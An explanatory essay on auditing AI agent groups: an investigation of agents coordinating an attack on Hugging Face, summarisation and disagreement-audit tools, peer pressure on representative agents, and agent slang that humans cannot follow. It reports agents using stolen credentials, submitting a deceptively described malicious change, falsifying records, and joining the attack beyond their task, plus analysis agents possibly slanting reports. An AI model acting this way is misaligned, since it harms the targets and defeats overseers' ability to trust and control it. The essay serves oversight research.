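The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. The researchers found many passages hard to understand, and the most important findings often did not stand out. They checked what they could by hand, but a single message or line of reasoning meant little without a lot of context. They had to take much of the analysis on trust.

The researchers caught some of the analysis agents' errors. One agent left out a large amount of the data behind an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, assigned to search all the transcripts for anything interesting, made many claims that did not hold up when the researchers checked them. The researchers also made mistakes. At first they thought PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects.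 They learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

Counting the entries reveals mistakes like the missing data, but a slanted summary is harder to catch. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository at Hugging Face, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up failed to make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another analysis agent to review the case, it answered that the first account may have *overstated* the problem, because the agent had approval from the board. But "the board" was only the other agents that used it, most of which were taking part in the attack.

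Both analysis agents seem to have adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which the researchers say GPT-5.6 Sol often did. The researchers did not catch either one in a plain lie. Asking the same model for a second opinion does little to correct this tendency. Wijk and colleagues warn that their report may therefore be too charitable about the reasoning and deception of the agents they studied, or may make those agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

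The number of messages on the board comes from simple text patterns that anyone with the data could run again. The agents' motives are much less certain. To find out why agents had joined the attack, the researchers had analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons each had expressed. An agent could have several. Interest in the scorer appeared in 97 transcripts, interest in solutions or other agents' attempts at the tasks in 89, and interest in helping other agents in 21. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully.

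### Relying on a model that took part in the attack

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models used in the attack, running about 5 per cent of the agents. As far as the researchers could tell, the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model".

The researchers therefore had to consider that their analysis agents might be deceiving them. GPT-5.6 Sol had already worked with other agents on things it knew were out of bounds, and the researchers suspected that reading about such cooperation could make it more likely to cooperate again. They did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have.

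Some readers of the report asked why the researchers had not used another company's model. Wijk and colleagues do not say whether they could have. It would have been a useful precaution, because although another model might have its own biases, it would be less likely to share those of the agents under investigation, and it would have had no copies of itself to protect. Auditors could also add transcripts containing known incidents and count how many the analysis agents report. This would help them estimate how much the agents miss, though a model that recognised the test could pass it and still mislead the auditors about other transcripts.

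Wijk and colleagues had six days on site, and they judge that a similar investigation in that time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. They therefore relied on analysis agents whose work they could only partly check. They believe that a reasonable human researcher, with similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written much more useful reports.

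### The terms of access

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The misconduct lasted longer. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May onwards. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that OpenAI's own report also describes agents gaining full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters between 13 and 19 July. The outside researchers could not investigate that incident, and their remit did not include how training had produced such behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

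The researchers could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and, by its account, had barred its own researchers from using it too. OpenAI had agreed to let them describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the report. The private version had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version, which therefore relies partly on paraphrase. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the researchers changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

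Critics objected to calling this an independent investigation. They argued that a company has power over its investigators, however honest they are, if it picks the questions, can delete passages and can decline to invite the same people again, and that it also gets credit for letting outsiders in. One critic compared the arrangement unfavourably with the access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require AI companies to admit investigators after serious incidents.

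Wijk and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They took no payment, though they used OpenAI's model for free. They state at the top of their report that, apart from what the text notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also concede that they were wary of discouraging companies from admitting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They nevertheless stand by their findings and consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

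The assurance about redactions has some value, because if OpenAI had insisted on removing something important, the researchers could have said so at the top of the report, even if they could not say what it was. But the assurance covers only what they saw. The narrow scope is the more serious limitation, since an investigator cannot report that a company has withheld evidence about a week that nobody was allowed to examine.

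OpenAI's conduct after the second visit counts in its favour. The researchers' test had suggested that the company's selection left out most of the relevant transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale, got a similar result, and supplied a set that was close to complete. The researchers found the falsified entries only with the help of this fuller set, so if they had published after two days, their report would have missed one of its main findings. But OpenAI could have refused, and Platformer notes that it had no obligation to make this much detail public.

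### The dispute over what the agents were doing

People who accept the researchers' account still disagree about what it means. Cotra, writing after the report came out, judged that the incident was more than halfway to a "full-blown AI takeover". In the passages Platformer quotes, Cotra points to the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their projects were and how readily they deceived, and argues that one more jump of this size could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told the story more dramatically, though his claims may not have gone further. According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, Patel described three successive "civilizations" of agents, and critics thought his account fanciful.

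Others regard the incident as an ordinary computer security failure. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented it. On this view, talk of agents with their own intentions benefits OpenAI by making its products look powerful and drawing attention away from its negligence. Before the investigators had published anything, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, told Scientific American that the software was not really "running amok".

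Khlaaf argues convincingly that weak security made the attack possible. The agents could leave messages for one another using only the minimal permissions they needed to install software, because the store did not separate its users. But weak security does not explain why so many agents took part. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it, and agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Better isolation would have stopped these agents without changing their willingness to join.

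The more dramatic accounts have a different weakness, which comes from how the evidence was gathered. The essayist Rao, in a piece written with AI assistance, describes a chain of retellings. The agents described their situation in words such as "collective" and "sacrifice", the analysis agents summarised those descriptions, the researchers wrote a report based partly on the summaries, and commentators turned the report into stories. At each stage it is easy to mistake the previous teller's interpretation for an observation.

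Some agents ended their own runs, or risked wrecking them, to gather information for the others, but this was less of a sacrifice than it sounds. Recruiters looked for agents that had little of their computing budget left, and several volunteers expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. One agent that still had a large budget gave in after reasoning that "our own utility" was perhaps "already near zero". The researchers found many cases of agents helping one another, but only 21 of the 100 agents they examined at the peak gave this as a reason for joining the attack.

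According to Rao, the agents clearly made plans and to some extent organised themselves, but nobody has shown that they adopted a goal of their own. Most were still trying to pass the test that OpenAI had set them.

Rao also suggests testing whether the agents' words affected their actions by changing only the words and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Vaid's experiments on cheating did this by altering the label that marked a cheat as accepted. Wijk and colleagues could not run such a test on the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had shut it down. To judge the agents' motives, they had to rely on what the agents had written and on another model's interpretation of it.

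## Summaries of summaries and audits of disagreements

The Hugging Face investigators relied on AI-written summaries because they could not have read 1,200 transcripts in six days. An AI can condense all of such a record until it is short enough to read, or people can examine only the points where the agents disagreed.

### Compressing a billion words

Recursive summarisation compresses a record in rounds. A program cuts the record into pieces short enough for a model to process at once, and the model summarises each piece. The program then joins neighbouring summaries into new pieces for the model to summarise, and the process repeats until one short summary covers the whole record. The summaries form a tree with the original record at the bottom and the final summary at the top.

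If the record has N words, each round shrinks the text by a factor of c, and the reader wants at most L words, the number of rounds is

k = log(N/L) / log(c), rounded up.

Suppose a group of agents leaves a record of a billion words, the model summarizes every 10,000 words in 1,000, and the reader has time to read 1,000. Then the number of rounds is k = log(1,000,000) / log(10) = 6. The first round produces 100,000 summaries, the second 10,000, and the sixth one, which takes about four minutes to read. A record a hundred times longer would need only two more rounds.

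But each round also removes nine words in ten. Suppose a bank's agents have handled many loan applications, and one sentence in one transcript shows that an agent used an outdated version of the lending rules. If each round keeps that fact with probability p, it reaches the final summary after k rounds with probability pᵏ. With six rounds, that is 53 per cent if p = 0.9 and 1.6 per cent if p = 0.5. For the fact to have a 95 per cent chance of reaching the final summary, the model would have to keep it 99.1 per cent of the time in each round.

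Even this is probably optimistic. The first summary of the passage has to cover 10,000 words of the record, while the last has to cover a billion, so a fact that looks minor is less likely to be included at each stage. A fact that many agents mention appears in many parts of the record, and only one copy has to survive. The final summary therefore favours what was common in the record, whether or not it mattered. An instruction to report any use of outdated rules would raise p, but only someone who already suspected the problem would think to write it.

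Newer models can take in far longer pieces, so they need fewer rounds. If a model turned 500,000 words into 1,000, three rounds would be enough to summarize a billion words. But each round would discard 499 words in 500, so p would probably fall too.

### Following one path back to the source

A reader can check a summary without reading the whole record if each sentence links to the passage it is based on. In the billion-word example, the reader can follow a claim from the final summary to one of the ten summaries below it, then to one of the ten below that, and reach the agent's own words after six links. Even reading all 10,000 words behind each summary on the path adds up to only 60,000 words.

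This exposes claims that the model invented or distorted while summarizing, but not omissions, because an omitted fact has no sentence in the summary that could carry a link. To look for omissions, a person has to pick passages at random from the original text and check whether the summary above them leaves out anything important. That gives a rough estimate of p for ordinary facts, but the sample will probably contain no rare ones.

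*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard: a group's work is auditable only if every claim that could affect a later step or the result traces back to recorded actions and to evidence that is still valid. A claim that traces back only to another agent's unsupported assertion would fail this test. The paper's system also lists the remaining work and who is responsible for it, so a task that an agent quietly drops stays on the list as unfinished.

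### The book experiment of 2021

The use of recursive summarisation for human oversight goes back to *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The OpenAI researchers wanted to train a model on a task that people had no time to judge. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, but could do a single step of the summary tree more than 50 times faster. So people wrote and compared summaries of short texts, and the researchers used this feedback to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time.

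The books were mostly novels and averaged over 100,000 words. The program cut each one into about 200 passages, and every round compressed the text by a factor of five to ten, so four rounds were usually enough. The model's input also included its earlier summaries from the same level, which covered the story so far.

The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15 per cent received a 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones. Ratings for whole books were much lower than ratings for any single step, because mistakes from each round carried over into the next. In a separate test, another model answered questions about stories more accurately from the summaries one level below the top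 than from the final summary.

Some of the mistakes came from reading passages in isolation. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also point out that a book can build up love or resentment through details too small for any chapter summary to include. The same could happen with agents that relax a standard slightly in each of a thousand decisions. No single passage would seem worth reporting, so the pattern would be lost in the first round of summaries.

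The researchers also found that the final summary changed considerably when they moved the cuts between passages. This is a weakness, but an auditor could use it by summarising the same record several times with different cuts. A finding that appears in only one version is worth checking against the source.

### Tools for agents' transcripts

In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues used summaries of summaries to monitor AI that operates a computer, an ability Anthropic launched in October 2024. They present this as promising but early research. Several tools from 2026 keep the reader closer to the original record by rewriting less of it.

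*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that labels a transcript instead of summarizing it. The user lists the kinds of activity to look for, and a model assigns one to each of the agent's outputs. The labels appear on a timeline, and each links to the passage it describes. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tried the tool on an agent that had to write a machine-learning paper. The agent delegated work to sub-agents 79 times, and the run produced almost 13 million tokens.

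Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the lead agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels agreed for 81.7 per cent of the outputs. The labels are therefore fairly repeatable, but the researchers had no human labels to check their accuracy against. The agent under study also ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so the labelling model may have been prone to the same errors.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) rearrange the original text without using a model. Their program follows fixed rules to group each request with the actions that followed and the agent's response. A model then reads the result and picks out decisions that the user should check. The researchers tested eight models on real programming sessions, each cut off before the point where the user objected to something. Models scored higher with the rearranged text than with the raw record in 22 of 24 comparisons.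 But no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures, so these models would still miss many of the decisions that users care about.

How much such tools help people is less clear. *Atlas* (2026) presents an agent's work as a tree of the options it chose and set aside. Fourteen participants said they understood the agent's decisions better and found the work easier than with a standard display. But people who feel better informed may not catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read lists of an agent's steps with summaries in between missed small errors with large effects. A new display that stated the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

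### Reading only where agents part ways

When several agents work on the same question, their reasoning often overlaps, so an auditor can save effort by reading the shared part once. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* tests AgentAuditor, a system that works this way.

A program first splits each agent's reasoning into single steps, then adds the agents to a tree one at a time. It compares the meaning of each new step with the meanings of the steps already at that point in the tree. If one is similar enough, the program merges the new step with it; otherwise, it starts a new branch. Agents therefore share a path through the tree until their reasoning diverges.

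An AI model, the auditor, then works up from the root. At each fork it receives the shared steps that led there and the next few steps of each branch. It checks these steps for wrong facts, faulty logic, violated conditions and unsupported assumptions, then picks a branch and moves on to the next fork. It can also keep more than one branch open in case an early choice is wrong.

In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so the group needs 36/12 + 24/8 = 6 pizzas. All three agents planned to count the slices and then convert them into pizzas. But one agent added the two kinds of slices together before converting, and another counted seven people instead of six. The auditor rejected each mistake at the fork where it first appeared.

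The researchers usually used three agents and tried four ways of organising them on four sets of questions in mathematics and general knowledge. On average, AgentAuditor was right 3.2 percentage points more often than a majority vote. In groups that debated first, it got 59.9 per cent of the questions right, compared with 56.3 per cent for the vote and 55.9 per cent for a single AI judge.

The benefit is clearest when the majority is wrong but at least one agent is right, where a majority vote always fails. In school mathematics, AgentAuditor recovered the right answer in 65 per cent of these cases and the single judge in 7 per cent. On harder competition problems the gap was much smaller, with 82 per cent for AgentAuditor and 73 per cent for the judge. AgentAuditor also used about 45 per cent fewer tokens than the judge, because it did not have to read every agent's reasoning in full.

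These results come from small models, and the advantage shrank as the agents improved. With the strongest model tested, it was between 0.4 and 0.7 points on school mathematics. The researchers also trained the auditor on questions with known answers, and a bank has no such answers for the loans it refused.

### Why a majority can be wrong together

A large vote is reliable if each agent is right more than half the time and the agents make their mistakes independently. Let N be the number of agents and p now the chance that any one of them is right. Let ρ be the average correlation between them, which is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The share of agents that are right then varies from question to question with a variance of

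p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If the correlation ρ is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as the group grows, and the majority is almost always right. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, however many agents vote. By this measure, N agents are equivalent to only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.2, a group of either a thousand or ten thousand agents is equivalent to about five independent ones.

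Agents can share mistakes without exchanging messages, because they often run on the same model or on models trained on similar text. When AgentAuditor was also tested on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, all three agents agreed on 40 per cent of the questions, but only 38 per cent of those unanimous answers matched the reference answer. On TriviaQA, which has simpler factual questions, 77 per cent of the unanimous answers matched.

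An audit of disagreements can't correct a unanimous mistake, because there is only one final answer to choose from. It also can't find a right answer that no agent proposed, and no agent proposed one in 83 per cent of the majority's errors on MuSiQue and 76 per cent on TriviaQA. AgentAuditor corrected 65 per cent of the remaining errors on MuSiQue and 48 per cent on TriviaQA.

### The agent that merges the answers

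In many groups, one agent reads what the others wrote, makes the final decision and reports it to a person. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily peers can mislead such a representative. The researchers told some of the representative's five peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. Each peer gave an answer and a one-sentence reason, and the representative then chose the final answer.

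The table shows the percentage of questions that two representatives, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini, answered correctly. All the misleading peers ran on GPT-4o. Each exam question had ten options. The reading questions test for racial stereotypes, and each came with a short text that contained the answer.

| Misleading peers out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
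| GPT-4o, science and engineering exams | 54 | 51 | 48 | 41 | 29 | 20 |
| GPT-4o, reading questions | 99 | 99 | 98 | 79 | 60 | 52 |
| o4-mini, reading questions | 99 | 99 | 99 | 88 | 83 | 72 |

On the reading questions, both models withstood one or two misleading peers but did much worse against three, even though they had the text and could answer almost perfectly when nobody misled them. Reasoning before answering helped o4-mini but did not fully protect it.

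More capable peers were also more persuasive. Switching three misleading peers to the larger model Qwen2.5 14B cut the accuracy of a representative running on the small model Qwen2.5 7B from 30 to 23 per cent on the exam questions. When a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the larger model's accuracy fell from 91 to 81 per cent on the reading questions but hardly changed on the exam questions. Appeals to expertise, logic or emotion lowered the larger model's accuracy by up to 7 percentage points on some questions and had no effect on others.

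Ko and colleagues compare this with conformity in people, but part of the effect may come from their instructions. They told the representative to choose the correct answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", so a model that followed the majority was partly following instructions. The peers were also deliberately misleading, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a current agent would give in to honest but mistaken peers.

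There is reason not to treat a merged summary as an independent check on the group. An agent that summarises its peers is in much the same position as one that represents them, and it may repeat a mistake because several of them made it or because one argued for it at length. It would be safer for ordinary software to list every distinct answer, along with the agents that gave it, before any model merges the answers. The reader would then see a minority view even if the summary left it out.

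### A consideration that no agent raised

In the invented loan case, the agents argued about whether to count the applicant's commission. None of them asked whether she could borrow the same amount over a longer period. With monthly repayments of 345 euros instead of 400, her monthly total would be 945 euros, exactly 35 per cent of the 2,700 euros of income that the income agent accepted. The bank could then have granted the loan without counting the commission.

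A recursive summary would not have shown the reader this option, because it was not in the transcripts. Even a perfect summariser, with p = 1 in every round, would have left it out. The links would not have helped, since they lead back to the same transcripts.

An audit of disagreements would have missed it too, and might have drawn attention away from it. All the agents took the 400 euros for granted, so that figure would be in the shared trunk of the tree. The branches would split over the commission, and an auditor could settle that question correctly without looking at the length of the loan.

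A reader is more likely to notice what the agents left out with a list drawn up before they start. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues studied, the list of research activities included forming hypotheses, and only 2 of the lead agent's 580 outputs received that label. An ordinary summary would probably have described what the agent did and left out what it hardly did. The researchers caution that a missing label is weak evidence that an activity didn't happen, because each output could have only one label and the model assigning them may have overlooked hypotheses mentioned in passing. Still, a bank that put "other loan terms" on such a list would see a count of zero and could ask why. The list helps only with considerations that someone thought of in advance.

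The agent's task in the same run came from an unpublished paper by human researchers who had worked on the question independently, so the two papers could be compared. The human paper cited 69 works and the agent's cited 46, with only 13 in common. A summary of the agent's paper could not have identified the 56 works that only the human paper cited. A bank could similarly give a few applications to a loan officer who has not seen the agents' work, then compare what the officer and the agents considered.

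## The Emergence World agents: ordinary words with private meanings

Summaries, links and labels help only a reader who understands the agents' words as the agents meant them. In September 2026 the New York company Emergence reported on groups of agents whose messages its researchers often could not follow, even though the phrases that puzzled them were mostly made up of ordinary English words.

### Eighty agents in eight towns

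Emergence has built a simulated world in which agents live side by side for weeks. The reason, according to *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), is that most tests give agents a single task and a score after minutes or hours, while agents in real use may run for weeks or months, long enough for their behaviour to drift.

The odd language comes from Emergence's second run, which the El País article *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes. Emergence set up eight towns with the same rules and put ten agents in each for 16 days. In seven towns, all the agents ran on one model: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max or Mistral Medium 3.5. The eighth town had a mixture of models. The agents could visit more than 34 places, read real news and use more than 120 tools. They also held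 roles, kept memories, earned and spent a local currency, and voted, according to *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

The share of messages that the researchers could not understand rose steeply within days in the Gemini, GPT and Claude towns, approaching 55 per cent for Gemini and 50 per cent for GPT, and passing 40 per cent for Claude. It reached 20 per cent for DeepSeek and stayed below 5 per cent almost throughout for Qwen and Mistral. The Grok town collapsed on the fourth day. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reported this as "up to half" of the agents' messages, which fits the Gemini and GPT towns but is at least ten times too high for Qwen and Mistral.

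These percentages are less exact than they look. According to Fernández de Lis, the company's own researchers read the messages, so the results depend on how well they knew each town and what they counted as understanding. Someone who had followed the GPT town from the first day would have picked up its slang and might understand a message that baffled a newcomer. A clear paragraph with one obscure phrase could be counted as understood or not.

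Comparisons between towns are safer, provided the same people read all the messages by the same standard. But Emergence ran each town only once. The ten agents in a town read and copied one another for 16 days, so their thousands of messages are not independent, and a second Gemini town might have developed different habits. The gap between 55 and 50 per cent is therefore very weak evidence that the models differ. The gap between 55 and less than 5 per cent probably does reflect a difference between the models, though only repeated runs could confirm that.

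### Decoding three phrases

Some of the slang is easy to understand, such as "the ledger remembers", which agents used to warn each other that the town kept a record and that past actions would count against them. They used the phrase nearly 5,000 times, or about 30 times per agent per day if it stayed in one town. SmarterArticles traces it to an agent running on a Mistral model. If that agent lived in the Mistral town, where the researchers understood more than 95 per cent of messages, this would show that a coined phrase can become very common without making a group hard to follow.

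The agents in the GPT town used the phrase "clean null" 863 times. In science, a null result means that a test found no effect, and "clean" adds that nothing went wrong with the test. The agents used the phrase to mean that somebody had looked properly and found nothing, and that the others could treat this absence as evidence.

In an invented example, an agent writes "water complaint: clean null". A programmer might read "null" as an empty field and conclude that nobody had looked into the complaint. In the town's usage, the message means that somebody had looked and the water was fine. To read it correctly, a person needs to know the scientific sense of "null", the local sense of "clean", and what these agents accepted as a proper test, which the message doesn't state. Baronchelli (2026), in *Neuralese in plain English*, reports that an agent later built a grading tool and made CLEAN_NULL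 one of its result codes. To understand that code, a reader had to know the tool's rule for a proper test.

"Cold read" is the most misleading of the three. Actors give a cold read of a script they have not rehearsed, and fortune-tellers do a cold reading when they guess facts about a stranger. In the town with mixed models, it meant an independent check that settled a dispute, presumably because the checker had not been involved before. The agents used it 1,472 times. An auditor who knows the definition still has to find out which agent did the check and whether it had stayed out of the dispute.

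One decoded phrase can unlock others. Agents in one town called independent reviewers "cold hands". Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, quotes an agent running on an Anthropic model: "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". With the definition to hand, this probably means that three independent reviewers went through a paper and that it improved after each review. Other lines resisted every attempt. The researchers could make nothing of "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted", although every word of it is in the dictionary. (Demurrage can mean a charge on money that its owner leaves unspent.)

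### Shorthand or secret language

Satya Nitta, Emergence's co-founder and executive chair, concluded that being able to observe agents is not the same as understanding them. The experiment supports that conclusion whatever the exact percentages are, because the company's researchers had the messages and still could not say what many of them meant. In the loan example, a bank with all five transcripts would have the same problem if the agents had given "reliable income" their own meaning.

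The headlines went further, with El País saying the agents had invented a language "to shut humans out", which implies a motive. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, replies that nobody has shown that the agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid their conversations. SmarterArticles also rejects the idea of a secret language. A patient reader with the transcripts can often work out a phrase that agents used 863 times in the open, without the key that a cipher would require.

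This reply is right about "clean null" and "cold read", but it does not cover every message. Baronchelli describes some messages as compressed, others as reliant on shared metaphors, and others as technical jargon that did not clearly refer to anything. A reader can have a compressed message expanded or a metaphor explained, but no glossary can help with jargon that refers to nothing. If most of the opaque messages were of that last kind, the percentages overstate how much the researchers missed. It would then be odd, and somewhat worrying, if the agents had acted on those messages.

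Outsiders could settle some of this with the data. Akkil and colleagues released the prompts, logs and configurations from the first run. It is less clear what outsiders can obtain from the second run beyond the company's report, though Baronchelli's later research covers towns of ten agents and the phrase "clean null", which suggests that at least one outside team has worked with those messages.

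### How a phrase catches on

Groups can settle on a word without a plan or a leader. Baronchelli and Damon Centola showed this with people in 2015. They showed pairs of participants the same face and paid them if they gave it the same name. Each participant saw only their partner's choice. One name spread to everyone in groups where anyone could be paired with anyone, but different local names sometimes survived where people could be paired only with certain others.

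*Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's, describes an experiment in which between 24 and 200 AI agents met in pairs and ended up with shared conventions. Baronchelli adds that a group could acquire a bias that none of its members had alone. A company that finds that one copy of a model writes clear English has therefore learned little about how ten copies will write to one another after two weeks.

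A word can also spread without being useful. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines 1,201 usernames that agents chose for themselves on a wiki. The agents built these names from pieces, as in OpenAIResearchHelperMay08, and only 256 of the 4,128 pieces they used were distinct. Newcomers copied what was common at the time. If six of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about one newcomer in five used it too.

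The paper reproduces this with a simple model. Each newcomer builds a name from three pieces. It copies each piece from one of the last thirty names with probability 1 − ε, and invents a new piece with probability ε. About 6 per cent of the pieces in the real names were new. If ε is 0.06, the model predicts that 83 per cent of names (0.94³) only recombine old pieces. The same model describes how first names go in and out of fashion among people. An auditor should therefore be careful with word counts. The agents may have written "cold read" 1,472 times because they relied on independent checks, or partly because the phrase was already common among them.

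Baronchelli and colleagues tracked newly coined names through 2.56 million messages from simulated worlds and from Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. Most names stayed local, but a few spread more widely. About half of the widely adopted names from Moltbook's first two weeks reappeared in April or later.

In the simulated towns, a new name could also refer to a new action. An agent could build a tool and propose it to the town, and once the town had voted to register it, any agent could call it by name. The agents built 50 such tools, 29 of which were each used by at least eight of a town's ten agents.

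### Colour words for objects without colours

The same researchers tested whether plain words can also acquire private meanings. In a guessing game, each group of ten agents had to refer to six objects with no distinguishing features. Agents running on Qwen called the objects "red", "green" and so on, although they had no information about colour.

The researchers then repeated the game with 20 new groups. In the last 20 rounds, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for agents from different groups. The objects had no features by which to match them across groups, so the researchers used whatever matching produced the most agreement, which makes even the 16 per cent figure generous.

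A person who joined one of these groups would understand the word "red" but not know which object it meant. Learning the group's usage would only partly help, because members of the same group still disagreed 37 per cent of the time.

A familiar word can mislead people more than an unknown one because it gives them no reason to look it up. Suppose the bank's agents start writing "income confirmed" when a second agent has repeated the first agent's figure. A reviewer will assume somebody checked the payslips and move on. If the agents had written "income cold-read", the reviewer would have asked what that meant.

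Emergence's percentages count only the messages that the researchers knew they had not understood. A message they confidently misread would have counted as understood. The low figures for Qwen and Mistral therefore show that those agents' messages looked readable, but the researchers may still have misread some of them. A stricter test would have readers predict from a message what the agents will do next, then compare those predictions with what the agents did.

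### Shorter messages by design

Nobody told the Emergence agents to develop new expressions or rewarded them for it. Other researchers deliberately put agents under pressure to do so. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) presents GlossoGen, an open-source platform for controlled experiments on how agents' languages develop. In one scenario, an alien called a Veyru falls ill on Earth. A stranger at the scene can see the symptoms but knows nothing about Veyru medicine, and has to consult a doctor who cannot see the patient. The Veyru gets sicker the longer they take to communicate, so a pair that plays repeatedly has a reason to shorten its messages. In another scenario, a game of spotting differences, agents under pressure developed their own language.

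Researchers can test what causes the drift by repeating these scenarios and changing one condition at a time. A single run of each Emergence town cannot show the cause. Besides monitoring, the GlossoGen team also worries that nobody can step in for an agent halfway through a task if the group's earlier messages make no sense to people. A loan officer who wanted to take over from the debt agent would first have to learn how the other four write.

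*When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) looks for compact notations that save tokens. A model studies some example problems and proposes several notations, each with its own symbols and rules. It then solves a second set of problems with each notation, while the researchers record its answers and the number of tokens it uses. Next, the model refines or combines notations, keeping the pattern of reasoning that worked and removing redundant symbols, ambiguous rules and conventions that tend to cause errors.

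The researchers track each notation's accuracy, length and reliability, and the kinds of question it suits. None of these favours a notation that people can read. But the method records the symbols and rules, which would give an auditor a key. Slang that develops in a chat has no key, so in that respect a notation designed to be short could be easier to audit than the English of the Emergence towns.

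Similar drift occurred in 2017, when Facebook researchers trained bots to negotiate with each other. The bots became good at making deals but moved away from human language, as the World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) reported. One much-repeated sample began "balls have zero to me to me" (Poetry Foundation, *'balls have zero to me to me...'*, 2017). In the popular version of the story, the bots invented a language and engineers switched them off in alarm.

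The bots began to drift from ordinary English when both learned from each other, so the researchers let only one keep learning. Its partner, which had learned from human dialogue, stayed fixed and kept using ordinary English. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017) asked whether the bots' output was really language. "Cold read" is easier to mistake for normal English than that output, which was obviously strange.

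### Recovering the meaning, and the cost

A glossary is the remedy that takes the least work. Somebody collects the uses of a phrase, proposes a definition and tests it on other messages. An entry for PHASEONE would have prevented the Hugging Face investigators' mistake about that name. But most coined names stay within one group of agents, so every group needs its own glossary, and somebody has to revise it when the use of a phrase changes, as it did when "clean null" became a result code. Agents could write the entries, but an auditor would then have to check those too. A glossary is also likely to leave out words like "confirmed", because they don't seem to need defining.

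Baronchelli recommends reading agents' words alongside their actions. On the message board in the Hugging Face case, for example, one agent coined the name RESETWATCH while writing about a reset, and another then used it for a program that recorded each reset of their environment. Agents also wrote HOLD and VETO to try to pause or block actions involving shared infrastructure. An auditor has to look at what the other agents did after reading a HOLD to learn whether it had any force in that group, because the word's dictionary meaning doesn't show this.

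If comparing one use of "cold read" with the log takes five minutes, checking all 1,472 uses would take more than 120 hours, while checking a random sample of 100 would take just over eight. The method also needs a log that the agents cannot edit, because agents can falsify their records, as some did in the Hugging Face case.

Developers can also try to prevent the drift. Mixing models may help, since Downes reports that agents used less slang and jargon when different models took part, but "cold read" still came from the mixed town. Requiring plain language is more direct. Baronchelli quotes a draft code of conduct from Microsoft: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it". Plain language makes messages longer, so they use more tokens and, in a task like the Veyru rescue, take more time.

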